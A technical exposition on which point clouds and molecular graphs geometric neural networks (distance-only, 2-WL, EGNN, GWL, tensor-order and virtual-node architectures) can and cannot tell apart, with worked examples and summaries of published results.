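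Other ties include two distorted ethene molecules, about 1 eV less stable than ethene's normal shape, and two carbon crystals, about 2 eV per atom higher in energy than diamond. Each ethene molecule has six atoms, so even small molecules can tie.

### Two rounds are usually enough

All these ties involve points that have the same list of distances as another point in the same structure. Hordan, Amir and colleagues (2023) show in *Complete Neural Networks for Complete Euclidean Graphs* that a tie requires such a match. If every point in a cloud (a finite set of points in space) has a different list, two rounds of refinement distinguish the cloud from every cloud that isn't the same up to relabelling and rigid motion.

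To see why, suppose $X$ is such a cloud, so each of its points has its own colour after one round. If a second cloud $Y$ has different colour counts, the colours already distinguish the two. Otherwise, we can match the points of $X$ and $Y$ by colour. In the second round, each point's new colour encodes its distance to every colour, and therefore to every individual point. If the counts still agree, $X$ and $Y$ have the same table of distances and hence the same shape. The argument is similar for random graphs, where every node also gets its own colour.

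Clouds of three or more points almost always meet the condition. One proof uses a formula from Delle Rose, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2023), in *Three iterations of (d-1)-WL test distinguish non isometric clouds*. Let $f(x)$ be the sum of the squared distances from $x$ to all $n$ points, and let $b$ be the barycentre, the average of their positions. Then

$$|x - b|^2 = \frac{1}{n}\Big(f(x) - \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{y} f(y)\Big).$$

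For the hexagon, $f(x) = 1 + 1 + 3 + 3 + 4 = 12$ at every node, and the formula gives (12 − 72/12)/6 = 1, which is the radius. Two points with the same list of distances have the same $f$, so they are equally far from the barycentre. This condition is an equation on the coordinates that holds only on a set of measure zero. Distance-only networks are therefore generically complete when every pair of points is joined, meaning that they fail only on such a set.

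*On the Completeness of Invariant Geometric Deep Learning Models* narrows the possible failures further. After refinement, we can assign a weight to each colour and compute the cloud's weighted centre. If different choices of weights give at least two different centres, a distance-only network separates the cloud from every other one. In water, for example, putting all the weight on the oxygen atom gives a different centre from weighting the three atoms equally.

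In the hexagon and the turned triangles, all nodes have the same colour, so there is only one centre. In Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti's one-period structures, each colour belongs to a pair of opposite points, so every weighting gives the same centre. But a single centre doesn't guarantee a tie. A regular tetrahedron also has only one centre, and it doesn't tie because no other set of four points has six equal distances.

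### Colouring pairs of points

2-WL, which colours ordered pairs of nodes, separates the hexagon from the turned triangles in one round. The initial colour of a pair $(u, v)$ is now the distance between its nodes. The test then goes through every node $w$ and records its distances to $u$ and $v$ together. If $u$ and $v$ are at distance 1, the other four nodes contribute:

| Arrangement | Distances of the four nodes to $u$ and $v$ |
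|---|---|
| Hexagon | (1, √3), (√3, 1), (√3, 2), (2, √3) |
| Turned triangles | (1, 1), (√3, √3), (√3, 2), (2, √3) |

The entry (1, 1) is the third corner of a triangle, and no node of the hexagon has that entry. Ordinary refinement collects the distances to $u$ and to $v$ in separate lists, so it loses the information that both belong to the same node. Counting all 20 triples of nodes gives the same contrast:

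| Distances within the triple | Hexagon | Turned triangles |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 1, √3 | 6 | 0 |
| 1, √3, √3 | 0 | 6 |
| √3, √3, √3 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, √3, 2 | 12 | 12 |

Delle Rose and colleagues prove that three rounds of 2-WL are complete for points in 3D, meaning that two clouds with the same colour counts are the same up to a rigid motion. More generally, three rounds of $(d-1)$-WL are complete in $d$ dimensions for every $d \geq 2$. Ordinary colour refinement is therefore complete for clouds in the plane, so no flat arrangement of two triangles can tie with the hexagon. The ties above show that it is incomplete in 3D, so 2-WL is the lowest level that suffices there. Whether one or two rounds of 2-WL would also be enough is an open question, but one round of 3-WL, which takes more computation, is enough.

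### Rebuilding the points from the colours

The proof is a procedure for recovering the positions from the colours. In the plane, for example, the first round gives every point's distance to the barycentre, by the formula above. After the second round, the colour of a point $u$ lists every other point's distances to $u$ and to the barycentre. The third round adds the corresponding lists for all the other points.

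We put the barycentre at the origin and choose a point $u$ away from it. We then choose $v$ to make the angle $\alpha$ between $u$ and $v$ at the origin as small as possible but not zero. (If all the points lie on the line through $u$ and the origin, their distances determine their positions.) We can place $u$ and $v$ because we know their distances to the origin and to each other.

Any other point has at most two possible positions, mirror images across the line through the origin and $u$. The list for $v$ likewise leaves two positions, mirror images across the line through the origin and $v$. No point lies strictly inside the wedge between $u$ and $v$, since it would make a smaller angle with $u$ than $v$ does. If one of a point's two possible positions falls there, the point must be at the other.

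Once we have placed and removed all such points, the reflections of the wedge are also empty, so the empty region now covers an angle of $3\alpha$ instead of $\alpha$. Repeating the step widens it to $5\alpha$, then $7\alpha$, until it covers the whole plane and every point has a position.

In three dimensions, a point's distances to $u$ and the barycentre leave a circle of possible positions, which is why colouring single points is no longer enough. The colour of a pair gives distances to three reference points, namely the two nodes of the pair and the barycentre. These distances normally leave two possible positions, which are mirror images in the plane through the reference points. The procedure then uses three planes and an empty cone instead of two lines and a wedge.

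Because distances are the only input, 2-WL gives the same result for mirror images. Hordan and colleagues describe a variant for applications where mirror images are different substances. It adds the signed volume $(x_u \times x_v) \cdot x_w$, computed with the barycentre at the origin, to the information collected for each node $w$.

### Marking a node instead

A network can separate all clouds without the full 2-WL update. *On the Completeness of Invariant Geometric Deep Learning Models* introduces GeoNGNN, which runs a distance-only network once for each node, with that node marked, and combines the results. If we mark a node of the hexagon, the two nodes at distance 1 from it are √3 apart, while the corresponding nodes in the turned triangles are 1 apart. One layer identifies these two nodes by their distance to the marked node, and the next uses the distance between them to tell the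 clouds apart.

GeoNGNN can distinguish any two different point clouds if every node is connected to every other node and each run with a marked node has at least five layers. A marked node away from the barycentre provides a second centre, which the highly symmetric clouds lack.

Dym, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *A Complete Geometric Message-Passing Architecture for Point Clouds*, tested GeoNGNN and a distance-only network on 21 pairs of point clouds that cannot be told apart from distances alone. Four of the pairs come from the construction of Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti, with one to four periods. With 100 random choices of weights per pair, the distance-only network separated none. They also trained each network ten times on every pair. GeoNGNN succeeded in all 210 runs, while the distance-only network succeeded in one, where rounding error decided the result.

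Both 2-WL and GeoNGNN store a feature for every pair of nodes. For a 2-WL network, doubling the number of atoms takes four times the memory and eight times the computation per layer, which is a serious obstacle for proteins. Dym and colleagues prove that features on single nodes are enough if some of those features are vectors that rotate with the input.

For small molecules, a 2-WL network that uses only distances requires a manageable amount of computation. In *Is Distance Matrix Enough for Geometric Deep Learning?*, such a network had lower errors than DimeNet on 11 of 12 properties in QM9 and on all 16 energy and force targets in MD17, a collection of simulated molecular motions. The network can predict accurately without receiving angles directly because it can compute them from the distances. It is unclear from this comparison how much of the improvement comes from telling more point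 clouds apart, since DimeNet can also distinguish all clouds when every pair of points is connected.

### When the network receives only some of the distances

Large structures have too many pairs of atoms to connect them all, so networks often connect only bonded or nearby atoms. The graph must then meet Sverdlov and Dym's condition of being generically globally rigid, so that its edge lengths determine its shape.

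A graph can fail this condition even if it cannot bend, meaning that its points cannot move continuously relative to one another without changing an edge length. Take a triangle and two more points, each joined to all three corners but not to each other. Suppose the two points lie on the same line perpendicular to the triangle's plane, the first 1 unit above the plane and the second 2 units below. Reflecting the second point in the plane puts it 2 units above and keeps all nine edge lengths the same. The distance between the two points falls from 3 to 1, so the nine lengths fit two different shapes. Adding an edge between the two points removes the ambiguity.

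The proof that rigidity is necessary uses an earlier result of Gortler and colleagues. If a graph is not generically globally rigid, then for every generic placement of its nodes there is another placement with the same edge lengths but a different shape. The network receives identical inputs for the two placements, so it cannot tell them apart. Conversely, one layer is enough if the graph is generically globally rigid, because generic edge lengths determine which nodes are joined, as explained earlier, and rigidity ensures that those lengths also determine the shape.

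Sverdlov and Dym suggest adding edges between nodes that are a few steps apart. In 3D, joining every pair of nodes at most four steps apart makes any connected graph generically globally rigid. A chain of 1,000 atoms then has 3,990 edges, compared with 499,500 if we join all pairs. The hexagon becomes a complete graph, because no two of its nodes are more than three steps apart.

This does not help with a disconnected graph. If the only edges are the sides of the two triangles, no path leads from one triangle to the other. A distance-only network then gives the same output however the triangles are placed relative to each other, including when they are stacked or turned.

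### Do failures of measure zero matter?

A random arrangement of points has probability zero of being an exact tie, which suggests that ordinary distance-only networks may be good enough. Real data partly supports this. *On the Completeness of Invariant Geometric Deep Learning Models* searched QM9 and ModelNet40, a collection of 3D models of objects, for clouds with only one weighted centre. Measured positions are never exactly symmetric, so the search accepted clouds that were symmetric within a tolerance. Even with the largest tolerance, fewer than 0.1% of the clouds could be failures.

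The objection is the one raised earlier, that a smooth model also makes errors close to a tie. Hordan and colleagues make the point in terms of Lipschitz functions, whose output changes by at most $L\epsilon$ when the input moves by $\epsilon$. Suppose a model with this property gives two tied structures the same output, although their true energies differ by $\Delta$. Let the true energy change by at most $K\epsilon$ over the same distance. If we take one structure within $\epsilon$ of each member of the pair, the model's error on at least one of them is at least

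$$\frac{\Delta}{2} - (K + L)\,\epsilon.$$

For the first pair of water clusters, $\Delta$ is 3.35 eV. If $K$ and $L$ were both 5 eV per ångström, the error would still be at least 0.675 eV at a distance of 0.1 ångströms from the tie. The structures within that distance of the tie form a region of positive volume, so the probability of meeting one is no longer zero.

The region around indistinguishable structures may still be very small. Structures in Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti's periodic family have to satisfy eight conditions, so the volume within a distance $\epsilon$ of the family shrinks roughly like $\epsilon^8$. Halving $\epsilon$ divides that volume by about 256, and larger structures of this kind have to satisfy even more conditions. A model can also learn to separate nearly indistinguishable structures by letting its output change steeply around them, though it then needs more data.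 Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti suggest that this is one reason why networks with angles often outperform distance-only ones, but they call the explanation plausible, not conclusive.

Volume is also a poor guide to which structures occur in practice, because stable molecules and crystals are often symmetric. One of the tied water clusters is close to the most stable arrangement of four molecules, and a model of water has to get such structures right. QM9 contains single small molecules and ModelNet40 contains everyday objects, so the figure of 0.1% is weak evidence about such clusters. Exact ties are unlikely to be the main source of error when predicting properties of molecules like those in QM9, but the calculated energies are a good reason to use a network that can separate these pairs when simulating water clusters.

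## What do features that carry direction add?

The networks in the last two sections mostly exchange numbers that stay the same when a molecule rotates, such as distances and angles. An equivariant network also gives each node vectors that rotate with the molecule. A node can then combine the vectors it receives with the vectors pointing to its neighbours to find the direction of nodes it has no edge to.

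### One update of EGNN

EGNN, which Satorras, Hoogeboom and Welling introduced in 2021, is a simple equivariant network that moves the nodes. If node $v$ is at position $x_v$, one layer moves it to

$$x_v' = x_v + \sum_{u \in N(v)} w_{uv}\,(x_v - x_u),$$

where the weight $w_{uv}$ depends on the features of the two nodes and the distance between them. In the hexagon and the two triangles, all nodes start alike and all edges have length 1, so every weight has the same value $c$.

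If the origin is at the centre of the hexagon, the positions of a node's two neighbours add up to $x_v$, so the sum in the update is $2x_v - x_v = x_v$ and the node moves to $(1 + c)x_v$. In a triangle centred on the origin, the other two corners add up to $-x_v$, so the node moves to $(1 + 3c)x_v$. The edges now have length $1 + c$ in the hexagon and $1 + 3c$ in the triangles, so the next layer separates the graphs by edge length. The triangles' positions don't matter, because each triangle grows around its own centre.

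The same update separates the eight-node ring on the corners of a cube from the two squares, which DimeNet cannot tell apart from the bonds alone. All edges in both graphs have length 1 and meet at right angles. If the dihedral angle across an edge is $\varphi$, the update changes the length of that edge to

$$\sqrt{(1 + 2c)^2 + 2c^2(1 - \cos\varphi)}.$$

With $c = 0.1$, the lengths are:

| Graph | Edge lengths after one update |
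|---|---|
| Hexagon | 1.1 |
| Two triangles | 1.3 |
| Two squares | 1.2 |
| Ring of eight on the cube | 1.2 four times, 1.208 four times |
| Crown-shaped ring of eight | 1.212 |

After the update, edge lengths depend on dihedral angles, although no layer measures an angle. The 12-node ring and the two hexagons on the cube take two updates to tell apart. All their dihedral angles are 90 degrees, so the first update lengthens every edge in both graphs to 1.208. A second update with the same $c$ lengthens the edges to 1.499 in the ring and 1.502 in the hexagons. This difference is small, so a trained network may still give similar outputs for the two graphs.

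### The geometric Weisfeiler-Leman test

To find the limit on which graphs any network of this kind can tell apart, Joshi and colleagues extended colour refinement to geometric graphs. Their geometric Weisfeiler-Leman test (GWL) gives each node a colour $c_v$ and a record $g_v$ of the geometry around it. The test runs as follows.

1. At the start, each node's colour encodes its input feature, and its record contains that colour and any input vector, such as a velocity.
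2. In each round, a node collects its neighbours' records, each paired with the arrow to that neighbour:

$$g_v^{(t)} = \Big(g_v^{(t-1)},\ \{\!\!\{\, (g_u^{(t-1)},\ x_u - x_v) : u \in N(v) \,\}\!\!\}\Big).$$

3. The node's new colour is $c_v^{(t)} = \text{I-HASH}\big(g_v^{(t)}\big)$. The function I-HASH gives two records the same colour exactly when some rotation or reflection turns one into the other.
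4. The test compares the colour counts of the two graphs after each round, as in ordinary colour refinement.

The original definition also includes the old colours in the record, but they are redundant because the record already determines them. A rotation in step 3 has to turn all the arrows in a record together, including those that came from several steps away. The record is therefore equivariant and the colour is invariant.

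Joshi and colleagues prove that GWL separates every pair of geometric graphs that any equivariant message-passing network separates. A network separates the same pairs as GWL if it has enough layers and all its functions are injective, except that the invariant ones must give the same output when their input is rotated. The proof uses the same induction as the earlier proof for colour refinement, with records in place of features.

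They also define an invariant version, IGWL, in which neighbours pass on only their colours:

$$c_v^{(t)} = \text{I-HASH}\Big(c_v^{(t-1)},\ \{\!\!\{\, (c_u^{(t-1)},\ x_u - x_v) : u \in N(v) \,\}\!\!\}\Big).$$

In IGWL, a node uses the whole shape of its own neighbourhood but passes its neighbours no information about how that neighbourhood is oriented. Both IGWL and GWL separate the hexagon from the triangles in one round, because the angles at the nodes differ. IGWL cannot separate the ring on the cube from the two squares, because every neighbourhood in both graphs has the same shape. GWL separates them after two rounds, because two steps from a node in either direction lead to the same corner in a square but to different corners in the ring.

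### Folding the tree back into the graph

GWL's record is a computation tree with an arrow on every edge. Ordinary computation trees do not show which of their points are copies of the same node. The arrows supply this information, because the arrows along a walk $v_0, v_1, \ldots, v_k$ add up to the arrow from its start to its end:

$$(x_{v_1} - x_{v_0}) + (x_{v_2} - x_{v_1}) + \cdots + (x_{v_k} - x_{v_{k-1}}) = x_{v_k} - x_{v_0}.$$

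In a triangle, the arrows of the walk 1–2–3–1 add up to zero, so the walk has returned to its start. In the hexagon, the arrows of 1–2–3–4 add up to an arrow of length 2, so node 4 cannot be node 1. The walk 1–6–5–4 gives the same arrow, so both walks end at the same node.

Merging all the points of the tree that have the same total arrow folds it back into the original graph, with every node in its place relative to the root. Sverdlov and Dym use these sums to prove that $n$ rounds are enough to recover the positions in a connected graph of $n$ nodes. If all positions are different, the folded tree also shows which nodes are joined, so a single node's final colour determines the whole graph up to a rigid motion. Ordinary colour refinement cannot do this for the hexagon in any number of rounds.

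This argument depends on four conditions, and each can fail.

GWL can fail to separate different graphs when nodes share a position. Suppose we place hexagon nodes 1 and 4 at one corner of a triangle, 2 and 5 at the second, and 3 and 6 at the third, and then place both triangles of the other graph on the same three corners. In both graphs, a node at the first corner has one neighbour at the second and one at the third, so the trees and their arrows are identical and GWL cannot separate the graphs. If all nodes sit at a single point, GWL is no stronger than colour refinement. Joshi and colleagues show that such failures cannot occur when a distance cutoff determines the edges, because GWL then separates any two geometric graphs whose underlying graphs are not isomorphic.

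The graph must also be connected, because if no path joins two pieces, no sum of arrows gives their relative position. So if the only edges are the sides of the triangles, GWL cannot tell stacked triangles from turned ones, and neither can a distance-only network.

The network must have enough layers for walks to reach every node, and its aggregation must preserve the vectors it collects. GWL meets the second condition by definition because it stores every vector separately. Real networks sum vectors into fixed-size features, so opposite vectors can cancel.

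### What invariant layers cannot compute

GWL can distinguish two five-node chains that IGWL cannot. In both chains, the middle three nodes are at (−1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0), and the right end is at (2, 1, 1). The left end is at (−2, −1, −1) in the first chain and at (−2, −1, 1) in the second. Each node's neighbourhood has the same shape in both chains, so IGWL gives the same colours after any number of rounds. After two rounds of GWL, the middle node has the vectors to both ends. These distinguish the chains because the ends are $\sqrt{24} \approx 4.90$ apart in the first and $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.47$ apart in the second.

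These coordinates have the same dimensions as the five-node example mentioned earlier. Joshi and colleagues use that example to prove that invariant layers limited to one neighbourhood at a time cannot determine dihedral angles. The angle between the ends is 180 degrees in the first graph and 90 in the second. The example also shows that these layers cannot determine the volume of the enclosing box or each node's distance from the centroid. The middle node is at the centroid in the first graph and 0.4 away from it in the second.

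Joshi and colleagues call two graphs that differ only in their geometry $k$-hop distinct if every edge-preserving matching of their nodes pairs some node with one whose surroundings, out to $k$ steps, have a different shape. Otherwise the graphs are $k$-hop identical. GWL cannot separate $k$-hop identical graphs within $k$ rounds, and IGWL cannot separate 1-hop identical graphs in any number of rounds. The five-node chains are 1-hop identical but 2-hop distinct.

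Running $k$ rounds of GWL does not always separate $k$-hop distinct graphs, although Joshi and colleagues state that it does. Two flat chains of six nodes with edges of length 1 are a counterexample. The angles at their inner nodes are 90, 90, 120 and 120 degrees in the first, and 90, 120, 90 and 120 degrees in the second. Lining up the chains in either direction pairs some nodes with different angles, so the chains are 1-hop distinct. One round does not separate them, because each has two inner nodes with an angle of 90 degrees and two with 120 degrees, so their colour counts agree. A second round separates them, because it shows which angles are next to each other.

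IGWL is as powerful as GWL when every node is joined to every other. Each neighbourhood then contains the whole graph, so IGWL cannot lose the orientation of anything outside it. For example, one round of either test separates the hexagon from the two turned triangles, a pair that distance-only networks cannot tell apart at any cutoff. The five arrows from each node lie in one plane in the hexagon but not in the turned triangles. But the network has to measure all the arrows at a node together, which is harder than measuring their lengths. Joshi and colleagues recommend equivariant layers for structures with thousands of atoms, which are too large to join every pair.

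### Four layers are enough for generic positions

Sverdlov and Dym prove that an equivariant network with injective functions and $d + 1$ layers in $d$ dimensions identifies every generic placement of a graph if and only if the graph is connected. In 3D, four layers are therefore usually enough for a connected graph of any size, even a long molecule that takes many layers to walk across.

If the graph is disconnected, the network fails for every placement of the nodes, because shifting one piece changes no arrow along an edge.

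For a connected graph, adding features that carry direction gives each node its distance to every node up to $d + 1$ steps away. The network therefore has at least as much information as a distance-only network with edges between all those pairs. Such edges make the graph generically globally rigid (see the previous section), so their lengths determine its shape.

The network can therefore fit the overlapping pieces together in the readout, even though no single node has information about the whole graph. An earlier theorem by Wang and Zhang required as many layers as the graph's diameter, which is 999 for a chain of 1,000 atoms.

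The theorem does not cover graphs whose edges all have the same length. If two edges have equal lengths, the coordinates satisfy

$$|x_1 - x_2|^2 - |x_2 - x_3|^2 = 0,$$

which is a polynomial equation with rational coefficients, so the positions are not generic. The proof then fails, because it relies on each length identifying a single edge. The folding argument still applies to the hexagon, since its nodes have different positions, but it gives no fixed limit on the number of layers. It also assumes that a network can store arrows as faithfully as GWL does.

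Sverdlov and Dym built EGENNET, a network that meets the theorem's requirements for generic positions. Each node stores $C$ vectors, which start at zero. Each layer computes new vectors as weighted sums of the arrows between the node and its neighbours and of the vectors that the neighbours store. The weights depend on the distance to each neighbour and the lengths of the neighbour's vectors. After the last layer, the network forms combinations of each node's vectors and passes their squared lengths, which are invariant, to the readout.

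For graphs of up to $N$ nodes in $d$ dimensions, $C = 2Nd + 1$ vectors are enough for almost every choice of weights, so 121 are enough for 20 atoms in 3D. A result of Joshi and colleagues implies that any continuous invariant function that separates all clouds of 20 points needs at least 57 outputs, so the number of outputs cannot be much smaller.

On two artificial pairs of flat chains with equal corresponding edge lengths, EGENNET scored 100% using only the original edges. SchNet scored 50% on both pairs. To tell the chains apart, it needed additional edges between nodes two steps apart for the first pair and three steps apart for the second. EGENNET also had the lowest error on seven of eight chemical properties. Its largest gain was on the BDE dataset, where its error was 0.317 and the next best network's was 1.450. Sverdlov and Dym attribute the results partly to the data, in which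 few distances repeat, so the molecules are close to generic. The networks also differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of expressive power.

### Chains that need more layers

Joshi and colleagues designed a test of how well networks carry directions over several steps. The test compares two $k$-chains, each with $k$ nodes in a straight line and one more node attached at a slant to each end. The two attached nodes are on the same side of the line in one graph and on opposite sides in the other. To separate the graphs, some node has to receive the directions of both ends, which takes $\lfloor k/2 \rfloor + 1$ layers. Invariant networks that use only the given edges fail for every $k \geq 2$, because all the neighbourhoods match.

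For $k = 4$, three layers are enough in theory, but in the experiments EGNN and Tensor Field Networks (TFN), an equivariant architecture with more complex features, sometimes needed more. For longer chains, all the equivariant networks tested tended to need more layers than the theory requires, which Joshi and colleagues regard as preliminary evidence of oversquashing. The problem was clearest for EGNN, which passes on direction through only one vector per node.

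Sverdlov and Dym repeated the test with EGENNET, using 60 vectors per node. With three layers, it succeeded in all ten trials on the 4-chains. For $k = 12$, seven layers are necessary, and EGENNET was the only network that succeeded with seven. This doesn't contradict the theorem about four layers, because most nodes of a $k$-chain lie on a straight line, so its positions are not generic. The result suggests that the number of vectors matters in practice, since networks with the same theoretical limit needed different depths.

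### Symmetric neighbourhoods and tensor order

Vectors can also fail over short distances. If a node at the origin has neighbours at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the vectors to them add up to zero. Neighbours at (0, 1) and (0, −1) give the same sum, so we can't use it to tell how the neighbourhood is oriented.

Some networks therefore use features of higher tensor order. In the plane, we can describe an arrow at angle $\theta$ by the complex number $e^{i\ell\theta}$, where $\ell$ is the order. Order 1 is the arrow itself. For $L$ equally spaced arrows of length 1, the sum is

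$$\sum_{k=0}^{L-1} e^{i\ell(\theta + 2\pi k/L)} = \begin{cases} L\,e^{i\ell\theta} & \text{if } L \text{ divides } \ell,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For $L$ evenly spaced arrows in 2D, the lowest positive order at which the sum depends on the neighbourhood's direction is $L$. This is order 2 for two opposite arrows and order 3 for three arrows 120 degrees apart. In 3D, spherical harmonics replace the complex numbers used in 2D, and a feature of order $\ell$ has $2\ell + 1$ components.

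Joshi and colleagues tested this by training single-layer networks to tell apart two orientations of the same $L$-fold symmetric structure, which looks the same after a turn of 360/$L$ degrees. GVP-GNN, like EGNN, uses ordinary vectors, while TFN and MACE can use higher-order tensors.

| Network | 2-fold (%) | 3-fold (%) | 5-fold (%) | 10-fold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGNN and GVP-GNN | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
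| TFN and MACE, order 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| TFN and MACE, order 2 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| TFN and MACE, order 3 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| TFN and MACE, order 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| TFN and MACE, order 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Guessing gives 50%, so a network succeeded only if its order was at least the fold of the symmetry. Two orientations of one structure are the same geometric graph, and a network that predicts energy should give them the same output. The table therefore contains no ties. Losing orientation causes a tie when two symmetric parts of a molecule can turn relative to each other.

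Ethane is such a molecule, with two carbon atoms that are each bonded to three hydrogens. In its eclipsed shape, the hydrogens at the two ends line up when viewed along the carbon–carbon bond. In its staggered shape, one end is turned by 60 degrees, which lowers the energy by about 0.13 eV. Suppose the only edges are the bonds and nodes exchange only numbers and vectors. Turning either shape by 120 degrees about the carbon–carbon axis leaves it unchanged, so any vector at a carbon atom must also stay unchanged and therefore point along the axis. Such a vector carries no information about how far its end of the molecule has turned. Neither carbon can pass this information to the other, so the network gives the two shapes the same output at every depth.

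GWL separates the two shapes of ethane in two rounds, because each carbon's record then contains the arrows to all six hydrogens. A network with features of order 3 can also separate them, because the three hydrogens on a carbon produce an order-3 pattern around the axis, and turning them by 60 degrees reverses its sign. Another option is to give the network edges between hydrogens at opposite ends, whose distances differ in the two shapes. EGENNET's guarantee does not cover ethane, because the molecule's repeated bond lengths make the positions non-generic.

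### How high does the order have to be?

Dym and Maron proved that TFN can separate all point clouds if its order is high enough, but did not determine how high. *Degree Bounds for Separating Polynomial and Neural Invariants for Point Clouds* (Hordan, Derksen and colleagues, 2026) gives the first explicit bounds. It studies the degree of the invariant polynomials needed to separate all clouds of $n$ points, because higher-order features let a network compute higher-degree polynomials.

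In 3D, a degree of at least $n^2/4 - 1$ is necessary, and degree $18n^2 - 18n + 9$ is always enough. The lower bound comes from two regular polygons with a common centre that turn in opposite directions. For $n = 8$, the polygons are a pentagon and a triangle, and their combined shape repeats whenever the relative angle changes by 24 degrees. Every invariant polynomial of degree below 15 has the same value at all relative angles, so it cannot detect how the shape changes between repeats.

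For six points, the upper bound is 549, so the theorem guarantees that TFN separates all clouds if it has 1,098 layers and features up to order 549. A slightly modified MACE needs only one layer with features up to order 274, because it multiplies up to five features together. Joshi and colleagues used order 2 by default in their experiments.

These orders are sufficient but probably much higher than necessary, because the proof uses the networks only to compute polynomials, and they can also compute other functions. Hordan and colleagues leave open whether TFN and MACE could separate all clouds with an order that doesn't depend on $n$. The order needed also depends on the architecture. The complete network of Dym and colleagues, described in the previous section, joins all pairs of points and needs only numbers and vectors.

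With a distance cutoff, the required order can depend not on $n$ but on $K$, the largest number of points within the cutoff distance of any location. Hordan and colleagues prove this for clouds in which neighbouring regions overlap enough to fit together and no two ordered sets of four points have the same shape. The second condition excludes most symmetric structures.

They also prove a lower bound for MACE, using a central point and two rings that turn about a common axis. The distances that change as the rings turn exceed the cutoff, so the model cannot use them. The rings pose the same problem as the two ends of ethane, but with higher symmetry. If MACE uses features up to order 3, multiplies up to three messages together and has its usual readout, it fails on some of these clouds at the following sizes.

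| Layers | Fails on some clouds with |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11 or more points |
| 2 | 39 or more points |
| 3 | 119 or more points |

Each extra layer multiplies features that are already products, so adding layers partly makes up for low order. The table covers specially constructed point clouds, and a low-order model may still work well on ordinary molecules with many more atoms.

Raising the order is not the only way to make an equivariant network complete. Cen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Invariant Learning in Equivariant GNNs*, start from the output. If a network has to predict one vector for a graph $G$, three independent vectors $v_1, v_2, v_3$ computed from $G$ are enough, because every possible answer has the form

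$$w_1(G)\,v_1 + w_2(G)\,v_2 + w_3(G)\,v_3.$$

The weights are ordinary numbers, but they must be able to depend on the complete shape of the graph. The method therefore first computes an invariant description that two geometric graphs share only if they are the same. One way is to choose four nodes that do not lie in a plane and record every node's distances to them, which fixes all the positions. Repeating this for every choice of four nodes makes the description independent of the choice, but the amount of computation grows like $n^6$. A faster method for asymmetric graphs reduces this to $n^2$.

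Adding this description to EGNN raised its score from 50% to 100% on two pairs of neighbourhoods that it could not otherwise separate. In predicting the motion of five charged particles, the best one-layer version reduced the error from 0.042 to about 0.007. With four layers, the error was already down to 0.0071 without the description, and adding it reduced the error to 0.0045. For symmetric graphs, Cen and colleagues leave open whether networks like EGNN, which only add vectors with numerical weights, can produce all the directional features that the method needs. Networks that multiply higher-order features together, such as TFN, can produce them.

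## Does an auxiliary node with a position in space break the remaining ties?

A virtual node without a position never separates two graphs that colour refinement cannot separate. If the node has a position, its edges have lengths and directions, which can provide measurements that the original edges lack. Which ties the node breaks depends on its position and on which of these measurements the network uses.

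### VN-EGNN and FastEGNN

Sestak, Schneckenreiter and colleagues (2024), in *VN-EGNN*, added virtual nodes to EGNN to find binding sites, the regions of a protein where a drug molecule can attach. Each layer has three phases:

1. The original nodes exchange messages along the original edges and update their features and positions, as in EGNN.
2. Every original node sends a message to every virtual node, and the virtual nodes update their features and positions.
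3. Every virtual node sends a message back to every original node, and the original nodes update a second time.

In the second phase, a virtual node at $z$ moves to

$$z' = z + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\frac{x_i - z}{\lVert x_i - z\rVert},$$

where $N$ is the number of original nodes and the weight $w_i$ depends on the features of the two nodes and the distance between them. The other phases move the original nodes by similar rules. The messages themselves contain only features and distances, so directions matter only through these movements.

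In VN-EGNN, the final position of a virtual node is the predicted centre of a binding site. On the COACH420 benchmark, plain EGNN came within 4 ångströms of the true centre in 15.6% of cases. VN-EGNN did so in 50.3%, or 60.5% with features from a pretrained protein model. Sestak and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to predicting the centre directly instead of first labelling atoms and averaging their positions, so the result is weak evidence on whether virtual nodes break ties.

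FastEGNN, a network for simulating large physical systems, starts all its virtual nodes at the centre of mass, the average position of the original nodes. *Fast and Distributed Equivariant Graph Neural Networks by Virtual Node Learning* (Zhang, Cen and colleagues, 2025) gives each virtual node its own learned starting feature and a fixed place in an ordered list, so that the nodes can move apart in later layers. An extra term in the training loss is lower when virtual nodes are close to original nodes and far from one another.

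Virtual nodes can replace many of the original edges in some simulations. On a dataset of falling water with about 7,800 particles, EGNN's error was 6.00 (in units of $10^{-4}$), and FastEGNN, which adds three virtual nodes, reduced it to 2.58. With all the original edges removed, the error was 3.60 for FastEGNN and 12.38 for EGNN. For 100 charged particles, however, removing all the original edges raised FastEGNN's error about ninefold. The force on each charged particle depends on its distance from each of the other 99, and three virtual nodes represent those distances poorly.

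### One round with one node

Sestak and colleagues also consider two geometric graphs that have the same underlying graph but different shapes, such as two conformations of one molecule. In their Proposition 2, they claim that one round of GWL separates the two if we add a single virtual node to each.

After one round, the virtual node's record contains an arrow to every original node. The proof lays two matching, same-shaped pieces of the graphs on top of each other and puts the virtual node at the same point in both. Since the whole graphs have different shapes, some node outside the matching pieces is in a different place relative to them, so the two sets of arrows differ.

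Unlike the proposition, the argument covers underlying graphs that are not isomorphic, because the arrows do not depend on the original edges. One round also separates the hexagon from two triangles wherever we put the triangles, because their six points never form the same shape as the hexagon's.

The proposition is also too strong, because two graphs can differ only in how they join the same points. For example, we can join the eight corners of a cube in pairs along four parallel sides, or along two parallel sides of the top face and two sides of the bottom face at right angles to them. Both graphs consist of four separate edges. With a virtual node at the centre of the cube, every corner has one arrow of length 1 to its partner and one to the centre, and the angle between these arrows is the same in both graphs. The centre also has the same eight arrows in both, so message passing separates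 the graphs only in the second round, when the virtual node also receives the direction of each edge.

The placement is harder to justify. Laying one graph on top of the other requires both graphs, but a network processes one graph at a time and has to place each graph's node without using the other graph. This does not prevent separation if the point sets have different shapes, since the arrows differ wherever the two nodes are. But if the placements don't match, two copies of the same graph can also get different arrows. A matching placement ensures that a difference in output comes from the graphs and not from the placement.

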